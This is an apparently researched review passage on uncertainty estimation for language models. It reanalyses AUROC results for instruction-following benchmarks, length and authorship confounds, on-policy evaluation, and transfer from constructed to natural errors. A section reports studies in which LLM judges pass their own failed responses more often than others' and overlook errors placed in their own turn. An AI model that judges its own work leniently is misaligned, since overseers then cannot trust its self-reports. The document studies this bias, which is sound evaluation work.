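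This noise affects the main table because its probe results are unweighted averages over eight instruction types. Probes on three of the four models score 1.00 on language at the layer used in the table. Without language, the probes' averages on Realistic would range from 0.59 to 0.68 instead of 0.61 to 0.72. They would still be above chance, but LLaMA-2-13B's average would no longer exceed the 0.61 that sequence probability scores across all eight types.

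### The published summary and the table

On Realistic, Heo and colleagues write that sequence probability is the best method apart from the probes and that normalized p(true) comes second for every model. The second claim is wrong for Mistral, where verbalized confidence scores 0.53 and normalized p(true) scores 0.51. Normalized p(true) leads the next method by only 0.01 and 0.02 for the LLaMA models, and by more for Phi-3-mini (0.56 against 0.51).

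More importantly, second place means little here, because an AUROC of 0.53 puts 47 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50 for random scores. Heo and colleagues call normalized p(true) reliable on both Controlled-Easy and Realistic. Phi-3-mini's AUROC of 0.72 on Controlled-Easy gives this some support, but no result on Realistic does.

Two other claims need narrowing. The claim that self-evaluation consistently beats methods based on token probabilities on Controlled-Easy holds for verbalized confidence with every model, but normalized p(true) falls below perplexity for both LLaMA models. The claim that a network's middle layers consistently give the best probes is also too broad, because the middle layer has the highest average outright in only four of the twelve combinations of model and test set, and never on Controlled-Hard. The main table uses the middle layer throughout,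 which at least avoids picking the best layer after seeing the results.

The suggestion that smaller models often give better verbalized confidence is based mainly on Mistral. On Controlled-Easy, LLaMA-2-13B scores 0.67, while the smaller LLaMA-2-7B and Phi-3-mini both score 0.64. On Controlled-Hard, all four models score within 0.04 of each other.

### Results by type of instruction

Heo and colleagues also report AUROCs by type of instruction for the six methods that need no training, but the results for different types don't look independent. On Realistic, the 20 wrong responses to punctuation instructions average 174 tokens and the 12 correct ones average 51. Sequence probability should easily separate responses of such different lengths, but its reported AUROC is 0.57 or 0.58 for every model, nearly the same as in the row above. The language type has only 12 responses and should give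 erratic results, yet all 24 of its AUROCs are within 0.01 of those in the row above.

The most likely explanation is that each row covers its own type and all the types listed before it. This is an inference from the numbers that could be checked against the published code. If it is right, the last row gives the result for the complete set, and the averages in the main table give too much weight to the types listed first.

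The first type concerns how a response must begin or end. Its wrong natural responses average 411 tokens, compared with 243 for correct ones. Sequence probability scores between 0.67 and 0.76 on this type, which inflates the average, so the last row excludes it. Without it, sequence probability on Realistic drops from 0.61–0.63 to 0.57–0.58. Verbalized confidence changes less, to between 0.50 and 0.52.

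Models follow punctuation instructions least often, only 10% to 24% of the time, but the reported AUROCs for verbalized confidence on Controlled-Easy are 0.65 to 0.73. Heo and colleagues suggest that the models recognize these failures but can't avoid them, because nearly all their training text contains punctuation. If the row is cumulative, this finding is also undermined, because the high AUROCs describe all instruction types together and aren't evidence about punctuation in particular. The probe results do vary freely from type to type, and on Controlled-Easy the middle-layer probes score only 0.48 to 0.67 on punctuation, among their lowest results.

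The IFEval figures by instruction type similarly flatten out towards the bottom of the list, so the AUROC of 0.25 for perplexity on placeholders and postscripts may include another type of instruction.

### Can the share of subtle errors explain the gap?

Natural errors are presumably a mix of blatant and subtle ones. If the sets differed only in error severity, then by the weighted-average rule each method's AUROC on Realistic would fall between its scores on Controlled-Easy and Controlled-Hard.

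With verbalized confidence, all four models score lower on Realistic than on either fully wrong or subtly wrong responses. LLaMA-2-13B scores 0.67 on fully wrong responses and 0.52 on subtly wrong ones, so any mixture of the two should give at least 0.52, but it scores 0.51 on Realistic. The other three models score 0.05, 0.03 and 0.06 below the lower of their two scores. To produce these results, a mixture would need to contain 107% subtle errors for LLaMA-2-13B and 167% for Phi-3-mini, which is impossible.

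Each of these gaps is weak evidence on its own, because its standard error is about 0.03. The agreement among the four models is not four independent confirmations, since they score the same responses and an unusual sample would affect them all. The evidence from sequence probability is stronger. Its score on Realistic is 0.09 to 0.16 above the higher of its two controlled scores, or roughly three to five standard errors. Perplexity's score on Realistic is 0.06 to 0.11 below the lower of its two controlled scores.

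The Realistic score falls between the two controlled scores in only two of the 24 combinations of a model with an untrained method. In the other 22 it falls outside that range, often by too little to matter, but by 0.05 or more in 13 of them. This result also holds despite the possible error in averaging. In the last rows of the breakdown by type, verbalized confidence scores 0.03 to 0.07 lower on Realistic than on Controlled-Hard for every model, and sequence probability on Realistic is still 0.05 to 0.10 above both of its controlled scores.

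The probes are the exception, since all four of their Realistic scores lie between their controlled scores. But the implied share of subtle errors is 71% for LLaMA-2-13B and 27% for Phi-3-mini, although both models score the same responses. The weighted-average rule also assumes a fixed method, whereas Heo and colleagues train the probes separately on each set. A probe trained on natural responses can learn different cues from one trained on GPT-4's rewrites, so its intermediate score is not evidence of a mixture.

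### What else differs between the sets

Natural errors, such as a text that misses its required length by one word, might be subtler than any in Controlled-Hard. This would pull scores towards 0.5, which could explain the result for verbalized confidence but not for sequence probability, whose score moves away from 0.5.

Length explains that result much better. Averaged over the eight instruction types, wrong natural responses have 308 tokens and correct ones 235. Weighting the types by their number of responses narrows the gap from 73 tokens to about 53, still more than twice the gap in the Controlled set. If lengths were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200 tokens, close to what Heo and colleagues report for individual models, length alone would give an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.60, only slightly below that of sequence probability. If perplexity falls with length, the same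 gap would lower its score, which matches the result here. Scoring the actual responses by length alone would test this explanation directly.

The correct responses in the two sets also come from different models. GPT-4 wrote all of them in the Controlled set, while the four scoring models and the larger LLaMA-2-chat-70B wrote those in Realistic. A method's score could therefore differ between the sets even if the wrong responses had the same errors.

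The mix of writers is another confound. Phi-3-mini wrote 18.0% of the wrong responses in Realistic but only 11.1% of the correct ones, while LLaMA-2-70B wrote 18.8% of the wrong and 26.6% of the correct ones. Phi-3-mini's responses to IFEval average about 590 tokens, roughly twice the average for the other scoring models. Its larger share of the wrong responses could account for about 20 tokens of the length gap. A probe could also do better than chance by recognizing Phi-3-mini's style, without detecting whether a response follows its instruction. Reporting AUROC separately for each writer would show how much this contributes.

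Having several writers also makes scores vary for reasons unrelated to correctness. Suppose a method's scores follow bell curves and its AUROC is 0.67. If differences between writers widen the spread of scores by half, the AUROC falls to about 0.62. Even a large increase in this noise would therefore leave verbalized confidence well above the 0.48 to 0.53 it gets on Realistic, unless most of the errors were also subtle.

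Labelling is a less likely cause. Errors in the Controlled labels would pull the Controlled scores towards chance, so correcting them would probably widen the gap in verbalized confidence.

### Comparisons on newer models

Wang and Zhang tested their 24 black-box methods on natural answers from Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Each model answered 500 questions from each dataset. Three datasets call for open-ended answers: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (multi-step questions) and CoQA (conversations about a passage). GPT-5.1 judged whether these answers were correct. The table gives AUROCs for six of the methods over the 12 combinations of model and open-ended dataset.

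| Method | How it scores an answer | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single verbalized confidence | Reasons, answers and states a confidence | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy | Measures disagreement among five sampled answers | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Checks the answer against the samples | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Verbalized distribution | Divides probability among several candidate answers | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
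| Verbalized distribution, sampled | Repeats this five times and averages | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| SteerConf | Asks for confidence under cautious to confident prompts | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

The last two methods have nearly the same mean, but their order depends on the model. On TriviaQA, SteerConf leads by 0.89 to 0.83 with Qwen3-4B and trails by 0.77 to 0.86 with GPT-5-mini. This is what Wang and Zhang mean by saying that no method dominates. Methods that compare several candidate answers generally do well, and asking a model for its confidence repeatedly usually works better than asking once.

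Natural answers also complicate these comparisons because some methods score different answers. The sampling-based methods all score the same ones, so differences between semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT come from the methods. SteerConf selects its own answer, and the verbalized methods produce theirs along with the confidence, so their AUROCs are computed on different sets of right and wrong answers. Mean accuracy is similar, at 71.6% for SteerConf and 69.6% for the sampling-based methods, but their errors may not be equally hard to detect.

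More capable models also leave fewer errors to test on. GPT-5-mini was right on 95.6% of the CoQA questions when giving a single verbalized confidence. With only 22 wrong answers out of 500, the AUROC of 0.68 has a standard error of about 0.05. On HotpotQA, where the same model was right 62.4% of the time, the standard error is below 0.02.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using mathematics and programming problems as well as trivia questions. Results again depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering, but there were clearer winners than in the first comparison. Deg and EigV, which analyse the agreement among sampled answers, performed best overall. Both treat the samples as points in a network whose links show how far the answers support each other.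 Deg measures how well connected the points are, and EigV estimates how many separate groups they form.

Wang and Zhang rank these methods lower, with a mean of 0.78 for each, although Deg is nearly the best of their 11 sampling-based methods. The two studies' results therefore conflict mainly on whether other families of methods do better. The studies used different models, tasks and sets of methods, so a ranking from either one may not hold in another setting.

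Matta and colleagues report a much wider gap between methods. They tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 short factual questions from SimpleQA. Verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.559, and a normalized form of p(true) had 0.596. Sample agreement, the share of 16 sampled answers that match the one being scored, had 0.825.

Most of the verbalized and p(true) scores were close to their extreme values, so a correct and a wrong answer often received nearly the same score. If a method has only two possible scores, its AUROC is

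$$0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_{+} - h_{-}),$$

where h₊ and h₋ are the shares of correct and wrong answers that get the higher score. An AUROC of 0.559 would then mean, for example, that 92% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones get it. The stated confidence contains some information, but most wrong answers look as certain as the right ones.

The result for sample agreement is not typical of other models. On 200-question subsets, Matta and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.558 and 0.737 for six models from the Llama, Gemma, Gemini and Qwen families. These estimates are also imprecise. If a model answered 20 of its 200 questions correctly, an AUROC of 0.60 would have a standard error of 0.07. Matta and colleagues conclude that training on human preferences reduced one Llama model's discrimination to chance, because its AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, but with samples of this size the fall could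 easily be noise.

The two studies agree about Qwen models of this size. In Wang and Zhang's results for TriviaQA, a single verbalized confidence from Qwen3-30B scores 0.69, and averaging over five samples raises the score to 0.85. Repeated sampling therefore helps considerably on factual questions, but Heo and colleagues tested no method that uses it. None of the three 2026 studies separates errors by severity or uses constructed responses, so their higher AUROCs do not show that newer models would detect the error in a résumé with eight placeholders instead of the required ten.

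## Is scoring a supplied response the same as being uncertain about one's own?

Most responses in Heo and colleagues' test sets come from a source other than the model scoring them, but users usually want to know whether to trust what a model has just written itself.

A model's doubt about what it will write differs from its judgement of a text put before it. Let v(x, y) be 1 if response y follows the instruction in prompt x and 0 if it doesn't, and let π(y | x) be the probability that the model writes y. The model's chance of success on the prompt is

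$$s(x) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, v(x, y).$$

Suppose a model uses a comma in half of its attempts at a prompt that forbids commas. Then s(x) is 0.5, and uncertainty about whether the model will comply is appropriate before it writes. But any particular text either contains a comma or doesn't, so a perfect reader would score it 0 or 1. A method could estimate s(x) well and still be useless for judging a given text.

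Matta and colleagues make a similar distinction for factual questions, between a model's credence in an answer and the probability that it generates that answer. They call the assumption that the two match "sampling faithfulness". If a model answers "Canberra" in 12 of 16 samples and "Sydney" in 4, sample agreement gives a supplied "Sydney" a confidence of 0.25, the share of samples with that answer. This share measures the model's credence in "Sydney" only if sampling faithfulness holds.

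Once a response exists, it matters less whether the model wrote it or was given it, because a language model keeps no memory of having written something. If it processes its own response again after the same prompt and in its own turn of the conversation, it computes the same token probabilities and internal states as before, apart from rounding. The remaining differences are that a model's own text is text it was likely to write, and that the prompt can present a text as the model's own or as someone else's.

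### What each method measures

The meaning of **token probabilities** changes most when the response is supplied. Heo and colleagues had each model always choose its most probable next token, so perplexity on a model's own response shows how strongly it preferred its first choices. On a supplied response, perplexity also rises when the style is unfamiliar to the model. For example, the scoring model might give "Skilled" a probability of 0.5 and "Expert" 0.2 at a point in a résumé where another writer chose "Expert". If one token in ten is a swap like this, perplexity rises by about 10%, whether or not the résumé contains its required keywords.

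Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, note that word frequency and surface form influence the likelihood of a claim, and they propose a way to cancel such effects. They compute the likelihood of the same claim y after a prompt describing factual statements, z₁, and after one describing non-factual statements, z₀:

$$\hat{E}(y) = \log q(y \mid z_1) - \log q(y \mid z_0).$$

An unusual word lowers both terms, so subtracting one from the other should cancel much of its effect. On supplied true and false statements in English, a confidence score based on this difference had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for perplexity, 0.74 for normalized p(true) and 0.62 for plain p(true). Averaged over eight languages, this score and normalized p(true) both had an AUROC of 0.69. For instructions, it might similarly help to compare a response's likelihood after the full prompt with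 its likelihood after the task alone. An instruction that forbids commas should greatly raise the likelihood of a text without them, whoever wrote it.

Semantic entropy depends only on the prompt, so it measures the model's uncertainty about its own answers and cannot judge a supplied response. Its AUROC on the Controlled set would therefore be close to 0.5. Sample agreement can score a supplied answer when answers are short, but hardly any sampled résumé will match a supplied one.

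Verbalized confidence and p(true) can score either a supplied response or the model's own. For verbalized confidence, Heo and colleagues tell the model that the output "is generated by an AI chatbot", even when the model wrote it. In their p(true) prompt, they call it a "Response" and name no author. Their results on each model's own responses therefore come from models judging familiar text without being told they wrote it.

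A linear probe can measure different things depending on where the researcher records the model's internal states. A probe on the prompt alone can only estimate the model's chance of answering correctly, while a probe on the finished response can also detect errors in it.

### Same items or own output

Supplied responses let a benchmark test every model on the same items, so differences in the models' own errors don't distort the comparison. They can also include enough errors to test even an accurate model, and they match some real uses, such as a small model checking a larger one's answers.

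The case against is that most deployed uncertainty methods would score the model's own output. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, puts this objection formally in a paper on evaluating alignment, the extent to which a system behaves according to stated principles. On-policy evaluation uses responses that the tested model generates, with the joint distribution P(x, y) = ρ(x)π(y | x), where ρ is the distribution of prompts. Off-policy evaluation uses a fixed collection, Q(x, y) = ρ(x)q(y | x). For a loss ℓ between 0 and L_max, the average losses satisfy

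$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell]\,\right| \le 2 L_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no response in common. For uncertainty estimation, the loss can be the squared error that the Brier score averages. Suppose a method's average loss is 0.1 on plain prose and 0.4 on bulleted text. If a model writes prose 90% of the time, the method's average loss on the model's own responses (its on-policy loss) is 0.13. On a collection that is 40% prose, the average loss is 0.28. If the two sources differ in nothing else, TV is 0.5. With a maximum loss of 1, the bound on the gap is then 1, while the actual gap is 0.15.

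A loss that is never negative doesn't need the factor of 2, but the bound is loose even without it. Two models almost never write the same 300-token text, so TV is close to 1 and the bound permits any gap. The bound therefore proves only that off-policy results can mislead. How much they mislead depends on whether the two sources differ in features that affect the method's scores, such as length or format.

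AUROC is an average over pairs of responses, so the bound needs adapting. If P₊ and P₋ are the distributions of the model's own correct and wrong responses, and Q₊ and Q₋ those in the collection, then

$$\left|\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{P} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{Q}\,\right| \le \mathrm{TV}(P_{+}, Q_{+}) + \mathrm{TV}(P_{-}, Q_{-}).$$

Both the correct responses and the errors in a collection can therefore be misleading. Razeghi also assumes that both evaluations use the same mix of prompts, but the quality filter in Heo and colleagues' benchmark may have changed that mix.

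### The Realistic set is mostly supplied

The Realistic set consists of natural responses, but each of the four scoring models wrote only a small part of it, so the test is mostly off-policy. LLaMA-2-70B, which contributed the most correct responses, did no scoring.

| Writer | Share of correct | Share of wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 18.7% | 19.7% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 20.1% | 20.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 26.6% | 18.8% |
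| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 22.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11.1% | 18.0% |

AUROC dilutes the scoring model's own responses further because it compares pairs of one correct and one wrong response. For Mistral, 23.6% of the correct responses and 22.6% of the wrong ones are its own, so both responses are its own in only 5.3% of pairs. For Phi-3-mini, the figure is 2.0%. The remaining pairs contain either one response by the scoring model and one by another source, or two by other sources.

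These mixed pairs can distort perplexity because a model tends to assign the highest probability to its own text, whether it is right or wrong. If Phi-3-mini ranked all its own responses above all others and had no other information, its AUROC would be 0.47, because it wrote a larger share of the wrong responses than of the correct ones. Its perplexity has the lowest AUROC on Realistic (0.42), but the AUROC is also low (0.43) on IFEval, where all the responses are its own, so authorship is not needed to explain the result.

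### Own responses compared with the pool

When Heo and colleagues had each model score its own, unfiltered responses to IFEval, verbalized confidence had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.53, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 on the pooled Realistic set. Normalized p(true) ranged from 0.47 to 0.57 on the models' own responses and from 0.51 to 0.56 on the pooled set. Neither method performs consistently better on either set, but a difference would be hard to detect with results this close to chance.

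Sequence probability changes much more. The table gives the published averages. The figures in brackets are from the last row of the breakdown by instruction type, included because that row probably covers all responses. The length-only column is an estimate from the mean lengths and their spread, assuming the lengths are normally distributed.

| Scoring model | Own length in tokens, correct / wrong | Length alone, own | Sequence probability, own | Sequence probability, pooled |
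|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | 275 / 287 | 0.52 | 0.61 (0.58) | 0.61 (0.57) |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 241 / 298 | 0.59 | 0.54 (0.57) | 0.62 (0.57) |
| Mistral-7B | 251 / 258 | 0.51 | 0.56 (0.52) | 0.63 (0.57) |
| Phi-3-mini | 567 / 614 | 0.56 | 0.48 (0.49) | 0.63 (0.58) |

Phi-3-mini's AUROC rises from 0.48 on its own responses to 0.63 on the pool, or from 0.49 to 0.58 by the bracketed figures. Even the smaller rise is nearly three standard errors. Across the four models, the bracketed figures range from 0.49 to 0.58 on their own responses, but all are 0.57 or 0.58 on the pool. The models would produce nearly the same AUROC if their scores mostly reflected a property of the texts that affects all four models' scores similarly, such as length.

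Pooling responses from models that differ in length and accuracy can make length a signal of correctness, most clearly for instructions about how a response must begin or end. Phi-3-mini broke these instructions 78% of the time, compared with 33% to 42% for the other scoring models, and its responses to them are two to three times as long. If LLaMA-2-70B behaved like the other LLaMA models, pooling all the models' unfiltered responses would give averages of about 247 tokens for correct responses and 426 for wrong ones, close to the 243 and 411 in the Realistic set. The gap between correct and wrong responses is no more than 120 tokens for any single model. Sequence probability also does better on the pool than on a model's own responses for this instruction type, rising from 0.56 to 0.74 for LLaMA-2-7B and from 0.60 to 0.70 for Phi-3-mini, although the pool has only about 110 such responses.

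This effect is too small to explain the whole result. Even if every response by Phi-3-mini were longer than every other response, its unequal shares of the wrong and correct responses would raise the AUROC of length alone by only 0.035. Pooling probably also makes lengths more varied, which may matter more. Phi-3-mini's own responses vary in length by about 40% of their mean, while lengths in the pool probably vary by around 70%. Length therefore has more influence on sequence probability in the pool, relative to average token probability.

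The rival explanation is that the quality filter kept responses that differ from the rest in ways that help sequence probability. The selection does not look neutral, because Phi-3-mini should have written about 18% of the correct responses, judging by average success rates, instead of 11.1%. If the filter removed the missing responses, it helped create the imbalance between writers, and both explanations are partly right. The close match for beginnings and endings favours pooling, at least for that type. Scoring the unfiltered responses as one pool, and the filtered ones separately by writer, would show how much filtering and pooling each contribute.

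### The same error as own and foreign text

None of these comparisons holds the error constant while changing its apparent author. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, does this by inserting the same wrong answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. For example, the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 appears in one place or the other, and the model then continues. Tsui defines the blind spot as

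$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own turn has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error but didn't start to without the added word. Reasoning models had small or even negative blind spots, so the large average is a poor guide to current systems.

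The models did not write the inserted errors, so Tsui claims an effect of conversational role, not authorship. When errors the models had made themselves appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Failing to correct an error also differs from giving it high confidence, because a model may end its turn without correcting it.

The role in which a response appears affects the model's internal states. Tsui found a similar difference between the two conditions across datasets, in one Llama and one Qwen model. If changing the role shifts every state by the same vector d, a linear probe's score before squashing changes by the constant wᵀd. This can ruin calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged if all responses appear in the same role.

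Explicit labels also affect stated confidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that models became more confident in an answer when they could see that they had given it earlier. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges scored their own selections 5.16 on one dimension when the label was accurate and 4.60 when it named another model. Without labels, the study found no significant self-preference after controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. Like the change of role, a label that adds the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged, but labeling only some responses in a pool as "self" could distort it.

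### Self-preference on checked instructions

The closest evidence for instruction-following comes from *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Pombal, Rei and Martins had 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families answer IFEval prompts and judge whether each response met each instruction. IFEval's programs supplied the true labels. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failed responses by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A judge that is equally lenient towards both has a ratio of 1.

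On IFEval the ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47, and only those for Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen 3 235B (1.30) were clearly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, but its interval ran from 0.48 to 2.53. Suppose a judge that answers only yes or no passes 95% of correct responses and 40% of other models' failures. Its AUROC on others' responses is 0.78. With a ratio of 1.30, it would pass 52% of its own failures, and its AUROC on its own responses would be 0.72. With a ratio of 1.08, its AUROC would fall by less than 0.02.

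On a set of programming problems, GPT-5's ratio was 20. Favouritism could explain this, but so could a model misunderstanding a problem in the same way when it writes a program and when it judges it, whereas it may not share the misunderstanding behind another model's bug. Either way, a test of uncertainty estimation on supplied errors would overstate how well the model detects its own. Keyword and format instructions are harder to misunderstand, which may be why the IFEval ratios are so much lower.

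Findings on self-preference are mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes self-preference as real but small, varied and largely due to style. It cites one study in which rewriting both answers in the same style cut self-preference by a third to a half, and another in which eight of 20 judges favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other answer. It also cites evidence that judges prefer low-perplexity text whoever wrote it. Stated confidence would then partly measure familiarity, as token probabilities do. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found no substantial role for familiarity, but its design removed differences in writing style, which would be the main source of familiarity.

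### Does a model know more about its own errors?

A model's own responses would be a special case if its internal states held information about its errors that other models lack. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained classifiers to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. Classifiers that used the model's own states did no better overall than those that used another model's. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so a question's general difficulty helps considerably in predicting whether a particular model will answer it correctly. When Ashuach and colleagues kept only questions on which the models disagreed, classifiers that used the model's own states did better on factual knowledge but not on mathematics.

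*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) also found little evidence that models have private knowledge of their own correctness. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct. The 2023 study *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* had reported that token probabilities from a different model could outperform a model's own verbalized confidence. On such questions, knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than having written the answer.

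Probes on finished text show a similar overlap. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations, and found that a probe trained on one model could reliably detect such errors in other models' outputs. But *HACK* (2025) reports that a probe was worse at detecting a model's hallucinations when its training data were not specific to that model. The type of error may explain the difference. An invented citation is false whichever model writes it, whereas *HACK* focuses on cases where a model answers wrongly despite having the knowledge to answer correctly, and those cases differ from model to model.

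A missing placeholder, like the invented citation, is an error no matter who writes the response. That gives some reason to expect probes trained on supplied responses to work on a model's own. But Heo and colleagues report no probe results on each model's own IFEval responses, so we don't know whether the probes' average of 0.66 on the pooled set would hold there.

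## Do results on constructed errors hold for natural errors?

*Mycelium* sorts test sets for hallucination detection by how the errors arose. In a natural set, a model does its ordinary task and annotators look for errors afterwards. In a synthetic set, the designer creates the errors directly, as Heo and colleagues did for the Controlled set. In a semi-natural set, the model makes the errors itself, but under conditions designed to make them more likely. For example, models answer PsiloQA's questions without the context they need, and HaluEval-Wild uses real user queries selected because they are likely to cause failures.

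*Mycelium* warns that performance on synthetic errors doesn't necessarily transfer to natural ones. The warning is based on how designers build the sets, not on an experimental result. Testing it requires defining transfer.

### Three meanings of transfer

*Mycelium* defines a score as a property of a detector d and a benchmark B together:

$$S(d;B) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,E,\ell)\sim D_B}\left[\mu_B(\hat{\ell},\ell)\right], \qquad \hat{\ell} = \Pi_{B\leftarrow d}\big(d(x,y,E)\big).$$

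Here x is the prompt, y the response, E the available evidence and ℓ the correct label, all drawn from the benchmark's distribution D_B. The function Π converts the detector's output into the form the benchmark needs, for example by applying a threshold. μ_B measures how well the result agrees with the label. For AUROC, the average is over pairs of responses.

Suppose a detector flags 90% of wrong responses and 20% of correct ones. If half the responses in a set are wrong, 82% of its flags are right. If only 2% are wrong, 8% of its flags are right. This drop comes entirely from the change in D_B. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of wrong responses, but it still depends on the mix of error types in D_B.

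Results on constructed errors can transfer to natural errors in three senses. A method may get the same score on both, which matters for predicting how well it will work in use. The ranking of methods may stay the same, which is enough for choosing between them. Or a detector trained on constructed errors may also find natural ones. The ranking can stay the same even if every score falls, and a trained detector can still be useful if its score drops on natural errors, as long as it does better than it would have without the training.

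Heo and colleagues found that both the scores and the ranking of the methods changed between the Controlled and Realistic sets. Their experiment doesn't test the third meaning, because they trained the probes separately on each set.

### Does a method keep its score?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds passages relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) tested whether token probabilities reveal answers that the passages don't support. The tests used four models with up to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, HotpotQA and SQuAD.

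To construct errors, a model was prompted to make one small unsupported change to an answer, such as altering a date or adding a plausible detail. The result was kept only if a judge model found it unsupported. Correct and wrong answers were then matched within word-count bins, which brought the AUROC of the length-only baseline down to between 0.50 and 0.53. Perplexity had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.91 across the eight combinations of model and question set, with a mean of 0.87.

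Ansari and Agrahari then used the same four models to score 875 natural answers from the human-annotated RAGTruth collection. Perplexity scored between 0.52 and 0.62, with a mean of 0.58, so it kept less than a quarter of its advantage over chance. They conclude that the result on constructed errors is not an artifact of the edits. Perplexity does detect something in the natural answers, but the RAGTruth scores don't establish how much of the 0.87 on constructed errors comes from the editing.

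Editing alone could raise perplexity considerably. A model produced the correct answer from the passages, so the answer's tokens tend to be probable, and an edit replaces some of them with less likely ones. If a date with a probability of 0.9 becomes one with a probability of 0.01, the perplexity of a 30-token answer rises by about 16%, and it would rise just as much if the new date were also correct. A control with edits that keep the answer correct would show how much of the score comes from the editing, as it would for GPT-4's rewrites in the Controlled set.

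The RAGTruth comparison also changes more than the origin of the errors. Different models answered different questions, and Ansari and Agrahari didn't match the answers for length. Another experiment is closer to a direct test because it uses the same models and question sets as the constructed errors. The models answered 100 questions in each condition using one to four retrieved passages, and a judge model labelled the answers. The table gives the AUROC of perplexity.

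| Model and questions | Constructed errors | 1 passage | 2 passages | 3 passages | 4 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 0.88 | – | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Every score on the models' own errors is below the corresponding score on constructed errors. With four passages, the 95% intervals for Gemma and Qwen just include their scores on constructed errors, but Llama's interval, 0.50 to 0.74, does not.

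The one-passage condition is semi-natural, because it withholds evidence the model may need. In this condition, perplexity ranks most pairs in the wrong order. Ansari and Agrahari found that the models sometimes filled in missing evidence from memory, which produced fluent, probable text that the passage didn't support. Sometimes the models declined to answer but repeated unsupported names from the question. The two one-passage results are extreme cases that the paper highlights because they reversed, and only seven of Qwen's 100 answers were supported. Still, both intervals lie entirely below 0.5.

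The constructed errors could not have revealed this reversal, because each one departed from an answer based on the passages. A model answering from memory may never have had a supported answer to start from.

### Does the ranking of methods hold?

The ranking also changed in the retrieval study. Perplexity was the best single measure on constructed errors, but on RAGTruth the mean token probability did better with all four models, with an average score of 0.63. Both measures use the same token probabilities, but perplexity averages their logarithms, so a single very unlikely token affects it more. Small edits tend to introduce such a token, but natural errors may not.

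Semantic entropy scored below perplexity in six of the eight constructed conditions. This may be due more to the test than to the method, because semantic entropy depends only on the question, not on the answer being scored. Semantic entropy beat perplexity on natural answers in three of four settings in *The Illusion of Progress*. The two studies used different data, so this is only weak evidence that constructed pairs put such methods at a disadvantage.

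*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), an older study of machine translation, compared more methods. It collected translations from the multilingual model NLLB-200 in 18 directions, such as English to Yoruba. Professional translators marked hallucinations (content unrelated to the source sentence) and omissions. They graded each as affecting one or two words, part of the sentence or nearly all of it.

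For comparison, Dale and colleagues induced errors by weakening the model's access to the source sentence, multiplying the output of the layers that carry this information by 0.3. They annotated the resulting translations in the same way. In *Mycelium*'s terms, these errors are closer to semi-natural than synthetic, since nobody wrote them on request. The table shows a version of AUROC that measures how often a method correctly ranks two translations that differ in error severity.

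| Method | Hallucinations, natural | Hallucinations, induced | Omissions, natural | Omissions, induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| ALTI: how much the translation draws on the source | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| ALTI, reversed: how much of the source was used | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Unusual attention patterns | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
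| COMET-QE, a trained quality estimator | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| LaBSE sentence similarity | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| LASER sentence similarity | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| XNLI entailment | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

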